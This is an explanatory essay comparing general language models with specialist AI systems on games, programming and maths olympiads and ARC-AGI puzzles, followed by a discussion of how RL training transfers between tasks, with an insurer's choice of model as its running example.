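Outside the competition, language models have finished entire Pokémon games. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in about 406 hours, and GPT-5 completed Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had finished Pokémon Crystal, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had between them finished Crystal and Emerald. The emulator paused between actions in these runs, so slow reasoning did not hurt the models' play. Each project had its own harness and its own definition of a step, so the models can't be ranked from these results.

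They do show a breadth that the competition's specialists lack. Heatz's networks can reach the first gym in Emerald, but reaching the second would require more subgoals, scripts and training. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its agents finished only an initial portion of Pokémon Red, although Karten and colleagues cite it when crediting RL with completing the game. The agents had not learned to cut down the trees that block some paths or to solve the game's puzzles.

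General models may also come to need less help from people. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises Continual Harness, a later project by Karten and others in which a model builds and revises its own harness as it plays. Starting from scratch, the model closed most of the gap to a harness made by experts. A weaker model, Flash-Lite, stalled early, so the method seems to work only for models above a certain level of ability.

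### Have the 2026 models closed the gap?

The competition's language-model entries date from 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these newer models on nine games, including the race to the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue. Time was measured in frames (single screen images), which the game produces at about 60 per second.

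| Player | Frames to first badge | Multiple of human record |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 |

In the PokéAgent Challenge, the best pure language-model entry took about 5 times as long as the top human, and Heatz took 2.2 times as long. Opus 5's multiple of 4 in *SpeedrunBench* is hard to compare with these results because the two tests used different games, harnesses and ways of measuring time. *SpeedrunBench* also had no trained specialist to compare with. The gap between general models and specialists may have narrowed, but these results don't show that it has closed.

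General models came much closer to human records in another part of the test. Instead of playing live, they wrote out every button press for a level, replayed the list and edited it to save time. This works because the same presses always produce the same result in the game. On a short level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario, four models started from a slow run of 9,498 frames and had 200 turns to improve it. With one test per turn, they ended between 8,887 and 9,428 frames. When they could test up to 200 versions per turn, they ended between 1,847 and 2,228 frames, and the best was within 7% of the human record.

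These models had optimised their play for one level without any change to their weights. A general model with a reliable score and enough attempts can therefore gain some of the benefits of task training through search. The result is much less reusable than a trained policy because the list of button presses works only from one starting point. The search can also be slow. GLM 5.2 took about 220,000 tests over 114 hours to get within 3% of the record on a level of Super Mario Land. On the much longer Pokémon route, where models had only one test per turn, none improved its starting run by more than 1%.

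### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Game Arena, which the data-science platform Kaggle launched with Google DeepMind in August 2025, ranks general models by having them play each other. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the full ranking uses more than a hundred matches between each pair of models. The opening exhibition was in chess, and OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom, a chess news site, reports that the models worked from text alone, with no tools and no program to check that their moves were legal.

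Winning that exhibition is little evidence of o3's strength compared with a chess engine. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes a post from the launch in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that language models played games "not very well atm". Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* described them as still far from the level of the main engine championship, at a time when Stockfish had just passed an Elo rating of 3,700.

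*ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models, and none could beat Maia-1100, a specialist chess program that plays at human amateur level. Some lost to a player that chose moves at random. Fine-tuning on chess improved Qwen3-8B, a small language model, bringing it close to much larger reasoning models but not to chess engines. The paper appeared in July 2026 and probably tested older models, so current ones may play better.

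By early 2026, Google had added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena. Libratus, a specialist poker program, had already beaten top professionals at the two-player game in a result published in 2018. Game Arena's poker ranking compares general models only with each other, so it doesn't measure how far they are behind programs like Libratus.

Werewolf suits language models better, because players have to talk to discover who is secretly working against the group. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two positions in January 2026, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. An agent trained only on wins and losses would first have to learn to hold a conversation, so pretraining is hard to avoid.

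### Whether ordinary benchmarks predict skill at battling

A developer might hope to predict how well a general model will play from its scores on standard tests. A project called BenchPress found that such scores follow a simple pattern across 83 models and 49 benchmarks. The score $S_{ij}$ of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is roughly

$$S_{ij} \approx a_i u_j + b_i v_j,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are two numbers that describe the model, and $u_j$ and $v_j$ describe how much the benchmark depends on each. These two factors explain about 91% of the variation in the benchmark scores. Karten and colleagues added the battling ratings of 16 models and found that the same factors explained only 27% of the variation in those. The average size of the correlation between battling and a benchmark was 0.45, and the highest was 0.77.

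Karten and colleagues conclude that battling measures abilities that standard tests mostly miss. They may be right, but 16 models are too few to be confident. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.77. Some ratings may also be unreliable. The organisers spent $1.31 on battles for MiniMax M2.5 at about $0.12 each, which implies only 11 battles. A win rate from 11 battles has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and such noise lowers correlations even when two tests measure the same skill.

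Fujinuma and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement between two games of the same type. They had ten models improve one slow run of Pokémon and one of Tuxemon, an open-source imitation that is probably much rarer in pretraining data. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two games was −0.18, but with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5.

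## Programming, mathematics and puzzles: do general models catch up?

Specialists kept their lead in the Pokémon contest, but in programming, mathematics and abstract puzzles, general models have overtaken specialists that beat them a year or two earlier. The reason matters to an insurer deciding whether to train its own claims model. If general models improved because AI companies trained them on similar tasks, they may not improve similarly at settling claims, since the companies don't have the insurer's records to train them on.

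### Programming: o1-ioi and o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. An easy subtask might use inputs small enough for a slow program to handle. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

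OpenAI entered a specialist model, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It built o1-ioi from o1, a general model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, then added a hand-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares o1-ioi with o3, a later general model.

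1. The system treats each subtask as a separate problem and samples 10,000 programs for it.
2. The model writes programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system keeps 256 inputs, each of which at least 75% of the checkers accepted.
3. The system runs every candidate on these inputs and groups together the programs whose outputs match on all of them.
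4. It scores each program with a learned scoring function and deducts points for errors on the generated inputs or on the contest's public tests. A group's score is the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission it has already made from that group. OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.
5. It submits the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. After it solves a subtask, it discards any program for a harder version that gives different outputs on the solved one.

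The grouping helps because correct programs generally produce the same outputs, while wrong ones often fail in different ways. It also stops the system from using its 50 submissions on copies of the same idea.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points, in the 49th percentile. Fifty random choices from its candidates would have averaged 156 points, so the selection procedure added 57. OpenAI then relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, and o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So the model could write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the procedure couldn't identify them with only 50 submissions.

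On the same six problems, o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and still had to select among them, but used a very simple rule, submitting the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. o3 also did some of the checking before it answered. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the results, although nobody had programmed it to do this.

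OpenAI also tested the models on past contests from Codeforces, a programming website that gives its users a rating similar to chess's Elo.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without RL for reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, after extra RL on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
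| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra RL on programming added 134 points to o1's rating, and the hand-built procedure added another 407. More than two thirds of that 407 came from the simplest rule, rejecting any program that failed the tests printed with the problem. o3 then scored 510 points higher still without the procedure.

OpenAI concludes that large-scale RL can replace such procedures. This is plausible, but o3 differed from o1-ioi in several ways. It was newer and had much more RL, and the o3 version that attempted the olympiad problems had more recent training data than the one in the Codeforces test. The olympiad took place after that version's training data ended, and OpenAI searched the data for the problems and didn't find them. OpenAI also didn't report what o3 would score with o1-ioi's procedure. Most importantly, o3's own training included RL on programming, so although the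 comparison supports broad RL over hand-built procedures, it doesn't support prompting over training.

### Hand-built procedures return

Researchers soon returned to hand-built procedures, this time using them with general models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general OpenAI model that anyone can download. Their system generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn, much as o1-ioi had done.

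Some of the same NVIDIA researchers then combined a procedure with task training. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 past problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, write worked solutions. They fine-tuned two NVIDIA models, Nano (30 billion weights) and Ultra (550 billion), on these solutions. They also trained Nano with RL.

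They then used GenCorrect, a procedure with five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system submits ten that differ from one another. The next prompt includes the subtask scores and three earlier programs, so the model can keep what worked and fix the rest. The table gives average scores out of 600 on the 2025 olympiad, where a gold medal required 438.3. In the one-attempt column, the model writes one program per problem.

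| Model | One attempt | After GenCorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Nano, before task training | 130 | |
| Nano, fine-tuned | 280 | |
| Nano, fine-tuned and trained with RL | 291 | 468 |
| Ultra, before task training | 273 | |
| Ultra, fine-tuned | 304 | 502 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 332 | |
| GLM-5.2, a general model | 396 | |

Task training more than doubled Nano's score and put it slightly ahead of Ultra without task training, a model 18 times as large. Most of the gain came from imitating the worked solutions. RL without fine-tuning brought Nano only to about 149 points, which fits the earlier point that a model learns little through RL from problems it almost never solves. Ultra started higher and gained much less. Neither task-trained model matched GLM-5.2 on a single attempt.

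For the 2026 olympiad, the researchers retrained Ultra on solutions from GLM-5.2 and ran it during the contest, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously beaten the top contestant on an IOI problem set. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at once.

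This is a win for a system that NVIDIA built for the contest, but it isn't clear that task training produced it. On the 2025 problems, the retrained Ultra scored 59.4% on a single attempt, while GLM-5.2, whose solutions it had learned from, scored 66.0%. The researchers then compressed Ultra, which lowered its score to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast, so that it could make more attempts in five hours. They report GenCorrect results only for their own models, so GLM-5.2 might have done even better with the same procedure, provided it could run fast enough.

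GenCorrect also depends on good feedback. At the ICPC, a university contest where a program either passes or fails, it raised Ultra's average only from 9.0 to 9.6 problems solved out of 12.

### Mathematics: from formal proofs to plain language

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants write their proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced results for two specialist AI systems on that year's problems.

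AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A computer can tell whether a proof is valid, just as it can tell whether a chess game has been won, so Google DeepMind could train AlphaProof with a version of AlphaZero's method. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts.

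Together they solved four of the six problems, including one that only five students solved. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language. One solution took minutes, while others took up to three days.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in plain language, within the students' time limit. The problems change every year, so the extra seven points are a poor measure of progress. The shorter time and the lack of translation are clearer improvements.

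These models had received relevant training too. Google DeepMind said it had trained its model with RL on data for multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It had also given the model a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems. OpenAI said it had relied on general-purpose RL and more computation per answer, without narrow methods for the contest. Both broader systems overtook a specialist, but neither result shows that ordinary pretraining and a good prompt would have been enough.

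By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting in *GPT-6 Astra* that its general model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. AlphaProof's approach keeps one advantage, which is that a computer can certify a Lean proof, while a person has to read a plain-language proof to check it. An insurer that must justify its refusals might accept a lower success rate in return for reasons that a program can check.

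### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: very small specialists

Practice improves performance in programming and mathematics. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, for which practice was not supposed to help. Each puzzle usually gives about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules.

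Specialists nevertheless led on these puzzles for several years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best contest entry scored 53.5% with test-time training, which builds a small specialist for each puzzle by fine-tuning a network on that puzzle's examples before answering it.

Some later specialist models had no pretraining. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million weights, about one 25,000th as many as GPT-3. It stores a draft answer and working notes as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone.

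| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | | 24.03% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by the company Poetiq | | 54% |

The system built by NVARC, a two-person team from NVIDIA, is less purely specialist than the two small networks. NVIDIA describes its main component as a fine-tuned model with four billion weights. The team generated many artificial puzzles to train on, used test-time training, and added parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model. The system therefore also combines the two routes.

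By the end of 2025, general models were ahead of it on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contest, but the conditions weren't equal. Contest entries had to run within tight computing limits, and the foundation tested them on a fully private set of puzzles. It generally tests commercial models on a separate set, because testing them sends the puzzles to the companies' servers.

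The general models may also have been trained on ARC puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved puzzles for the foundation, its reasoning included phrases such as "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the correct colours for those numbers in ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. Chollet and colleagues infer that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They can't determine whether Google included it deliberately or how much it helped.

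Besides collecting published puzzles, a company could have a model invent and solve similar ones, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such puzzles, little in a private test would be new to the model. The fact that general models overtook specialised ones on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weaker evidence of learning from a prompt than it first appears.

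### ARC-AGI-3: new games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 partly to make this kind of preparation harder. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. At least two people with no preparation finished each game.

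The score rewards learning from few actions. If a typical successful person finishes a level in $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap so that very fast solutions can't dominate. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

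In the summer of 2025, the foundation held a preview contest. A small network called StochasticGoose won with a score of 12.58%, completing 18 levels across three hidden games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. The network used RL to learn which actions would change the screen, then concentrated on those to search efficiently for a winning combination.

When the full benchmark launched in March 2026, the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. If each of the 55 games had five levels, an agent could get that score by finishing only the easy first level of about four games at a human pace.

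StochasticGoose played three preview games, while Opus played a different and much larger set, so the 25-fold gap between their scores does not measure their relative ability. The foundation had also used the preview to improve the design. For the full benchmark, it rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, which would hurt an agent that depends on lucky combinations.

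Newer general models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 7.8% by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on another.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can retain. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model kept only its moves and brief notes, and it lost the oldest of these once the history became too long. OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with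 OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the harness, but the foundation found a similarly large effect in its own tests of Astra.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the memory features, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, even when the model did little or no extended reasoning. At its highest setting with these features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few actions.

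The foundation doesn't consider Astra equal to a person in general, because the games are small and predictable and have a fixed goal. A better puzzle score doesn't necessarily make a model more useful either. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The foundation's official ranking tries to exclude agents that people have prepared for the benchmark. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two ways of preparing them.

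*Task-specific overfitting* means building an agent with knowledge of particular games and then testing it on those games. The foundation released an extreme example, a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

*Domain-specific overfitting* means tailoring an agent to ARC-AGI-3 games as a group. A developer might train it on thousands of artificial games in the same style, or write a harness that contains useful strategies. Such an agent could do well on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games without being any better at anything else.

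Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and its results show how narrow preparation can be. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The model could evidently read the screen and carry out a plan, but the harness helped it find the right plan in only one of the two games.

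Task-specific overfitting would be useless to an insurer, because an agent that had memorised old claims would fail on new ones. Domain-specific overfitting is close to what the insurer wants to buy, which is an agent that handles every new claim well, even if it can't do unrelated tasks such as playing chess. The foundation excludes such agents from its official ranking because it wants to measure general intelligence, though it acknowledges that work on harnesses has economic value. The ranking is therefore a good guide to how a model copes with an unfamiliar job, but not to which agent a firm should use for a job it knows well.

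### The July 2026 milestone

The foundation also runs a contest for developers who do prepare their agents. In July 2026 ARC Prize announced the three leading entries so far, all of which were general models in a harness.

Tufa Labs won, as it had won the preview with StochasticGoose. This time it used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. Its agent, The Duck, writes and runs short Python programs to examine the screen and choose actions. The team reported that its hand-made tools made the model perform worse, while stronger base models and letting the model see the game as an image improved results. The third-placed entry could generate several possible actions and choose between them, but its best run had this feature switched off.

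These are the developers' own accounts, and the announcement doesn't give scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. Hand-made tools could hurt performance because they build in assumptions about the game that are wrong for some hidden levels, whereas a model can write a new tool for each game. Astra did this in a separate test with a harness that let it run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' movements.

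The second-placed entry kept some hand-written rules about where to click. Developers should therefore test each component with the current model, as the insurer should with its old fraud detector, rather than remove everything. The contest ends in November, with results due on 4 December 2026, according to ARC Prize.

### Scale, related training or the harness

The causes differ between contests. Larger pretraining runs explain less of the progress than supporters of the scaling hypothesis might expect. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, models without training in extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in pretraining. Larger models do seem to benefit more from other improvements. In the NVIDIA experiments, Ultra, the larger model, and Nano scored almost the same on single attempts, but Ultra gained 158 points between the first and last rounds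 of GenCorrect, while Nano gained 108.

RL on related tasks is the most likely main cause of general models catching up in programming and mathematics. OpenAI credits RL for most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 and o3. The olympiad models of 2025 also had extensive RL, though neither company published an experiment that separates the effect of RL from that of a better base model or more computation per answer. These results agree with Reed's view that models become good at what they practise. The general models caught up because their developers gave them practice in more subjects than any specialist model had.

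Training on similar puzzles probably contributed to scores on ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at roughly 40 times the price per task.

The effects of the model and the harness are easier to separate on ARC-AGI-3. Scores rose from below 1% to 62.7% on the standard harness, so changes in the models must explain that rise. The further rise to 99.9% came from memory features that OpenAI designed for general use, with no knowledge of the games. What changed inside the models is less clear. OpenAI credits a combination of pretraining, RL and work on alignment. A computer can score games like these, so outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI also trained Astra on similar ones.

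General models also catch up when labs train the specialists' methods into them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first drew out with prompts and OpenAI later trained into o1. The foundation expects the best harness ideas to follow the same path, so a developer who builds a clever general-purpose harness may lose the advantage when the next model is released.

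Knowledge of a particular job is harder for general models to learn. Chollet and colleagues argue that today's reasoning models can reliably automate a task when their training covers the subject well and the answers can be checked. Contest programming meets both conditions, but insurance claims handling meets them only in part. A general model will probably keep improving at reading contracts and calculating payments, because public text is plentiful and a program can check the sums. It has much less opportunity to learn how one insurer settles doubtful claims, where neither condition holds.

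## What training on one task does to performance on others

General models caught up in programming and mathematics largely because AI companies trained them on tasks in those subjects. No company can build training tasks for every job, so a general model's usefulness depends partly on whether training on one task improves performance on others. For example, training on public websites and coding problems may also make a model better at settling claims. If it doesn't, somebody has to build training tasks for claims too.

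### The dispute over how well models generalise

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' behaviour suggests that models generalise poorly. The companies pay suppliers to build simulated workplaces where models practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People learn on the job, without rehearsing every program they might one day use. Patel reasons that if models will soon do the same, this training is pointless, because they could learn Excel when they needed it. If they won't, he reasons, AI that can do almost any job is not close.

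Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a standard problem and "we could easily train for that." Patel thinks the researcher overlooked what makes people valuable, which is that nobody has to build a training process for each small task in their job. These tasks differ between laboratories and from one day to the next.

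In a 2025 interview with Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever compared current models to a student who practises contest programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He expected a student who practised for only 100 hours and also did well to have the better career. But the second student was probably more able to begin with, so the analogy doesn't show that the first student's extra practice did any harm.

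Patel answers two objections to his own argument. The first is that companies need this training only to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn like people. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve that problem, and he points out that an AI researcher doesn't need PowerPoint skills. The second is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools like browsers but says that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. This concession weakens his argument, because if companies would teach common skills in advance anyway, their doing so is little evidence of how well models generalise.

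A third reply is that training on enough different tasks could itself produce general skill, as Barnett and colleagues forecast for RL. Researchers can test this forecast by measuring whether training on some tasks improves performance on others, and whether the improvement grows with the variety of training tasks.

### Harder versions of the same task

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights in five text environments. They used GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard groups by how often the 7B model succeeded before this training, then trained on one group and tested on both. The table gives the 7B model's average score, out of 100, on the hard test tasks. The last column divides the gain from training on easy tasks by the gain from training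 on hard ones.

| Environment | No training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Gain from easy ÷ gain from hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (buying products on a simulated website) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid world) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
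| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |

Training on easy tasks gave most of the benefit of training on hard ones, probably partly because the agents learned to use the environment efficiently, which helps at any difficulty. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, for example, the 3B model needed an average of 4.2 turns per task instead of 10.8. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, although this order gave the best overall score in only five of ten comparisons.

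*Witness* (2026) found a similar result with puzzle games. Gains from RL carried over to boards the model had not practised on, as long as the rules stayed the same, and the gap between practised and new boards did not grow with training. For the insurer, this suggests that practice on simple health claims would help with complicated ones under the same contract.

A trained agent can still fail when its task becomes much harder. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, fine-tuned small language models to describe the current board and predict the next one, then trained them with RL. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached 59.8% success with this method and 25.6% with RL alone. They then tested an agent trained on a 6-by-6 grid with one box on a 10-by-10 grid with two. It succeeded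 in 0.9% of attempts, compared with 0.1% for a baseline trained directly on the larger grid. The researchers count this as generalisation to harder puzzles, but an agent that fails 99% of the time is useless in practice, and each figure comes from a single training run.

The Sokoban experiments also show that RL can make an agent more consistent but less varied in how it approaches the task it was trained on. With RL alone, the 1.5B model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. This loss of variety didn't happen in WebShop or ALFWorld, whose ordinary-language descriptions resemble the text in pretraining data. Sokoban boards are strings of symbols, which were much harder for the models to predict. An insurer whose files consist mostly of internal codes might therefore have more trouble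 with RL than one whose files are in plain sentences.

### New tasks in the same family

A further test is a new task that shares controls, rules or strategy with the practised ones. Luo and colleagues describe Gamer, an agent that learned the commercial role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail. Its developers trained it first on about 2,400 hours of play from this game and public collections, then on about 1,000 hours of annotated play from the game, and finally with RL inside the game. They kept two side quests out of training. Between the first stage and the last, the agent's success at reaching milestones rose from 34.4% to 80.0% in one quest and from 47.9% to 83.6% in the other.

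These are large gains on new quests, but the agent had already trained with the game's controls, menus and visual style. The insurer's equivalent would be a new type of health cover that uses the same forms, software and terminology as its existing types. The result doesn't show how Gamer would perform in another game.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B through self-play on three simple games and tested it on a more complex relative of each. They paired Tic-Tac-Toe with Connect Four, Kuhn poker with the larger Leduc Hold'em, and a very small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi with a less simplified one. A model trained on all three simple games improved by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% in the harder version of Hanabi.

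The choice of opponent strongly affected how well the training transferred to other tasks. The researchers also trained models against a fixed expert opponent instead of a copy of themselves. The scores below are normalised, with higher scores being better, and are for games in which the model moved first.

| Training | Tic-Tac-Toe | Kuhn poker | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|---|
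| Tic-Tac-Toe, self-play | 75.3 | 74.2 | 30.7 | 58.4 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe, fixed opponent | 88.0 | 63.2 | 20.4 | 47.4 |
| Kuhn poker, self-play | 69.9 | 79.0 | 27.6 | 63.9 |
| Kuhn poker, fixed opponent | 0.0 | 76.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training against a fixed opponent made the model better at Tic-Tac-Toe than self-play did, but worse at the other games. Part of the Tic-Tac-Toe advantage may come from the test, which also used an expert opponent. The Kuhn poker model trained against a fixed opponent scored zero in every other game, including both versions of Hanabi. Because it scored exactly zero in such different games, it may have stopped producing usable moves. Self-play had left KataGo with weaknesses in its defence, but here it gave the model more varied practice because the opponent changed as the model improved.

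Yuan and colleagues also report that training a model on games improved its reasoning on other tasks. When the model answered questions alone, its average over seven mathematics and general knowledge tests rose only from 60.7% to 62.8%, and its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 39.4% to 34.9%. Average gains were larger when several copies of the model debated (3.5 points) or worked together (3.0 points). The most impressive single result was a 10-point rise on a mathematics competition, which means the model solved three more problems out of 30.

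### Unfamiliar environments

Transfer was much weaker when Xi and colleagues trained a model in one environment and tested it in the other four. The table gives the 7B model's average scores on all test tasks.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
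| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The 7B model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it trained in (in bold) and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained an average of 50.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. Across the two models, 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose and 12 fell. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, since BabyAI has only 90 test tasks and TextCraft has 100.

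The biggest gain came from training on SearchQA, which raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. A convincing explanation is that both environments require searching. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, which returned many irrelevant products. The model trained on SearchQA had learned to search for the important details and pick them out of long pages. But training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, so transfer between tasks that share a skill can be stronger in one direction.

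The biggest loss came after training on BabyAI, when the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI supplies a list of valid actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, so Xi and colleagues suggest that the model came to depend on the list. But the 3B model had the same list, and the same training raised its WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The explanation may be right for the 7B model, but it is incomplete, and nobody could have predicted the loss from the environments alone.

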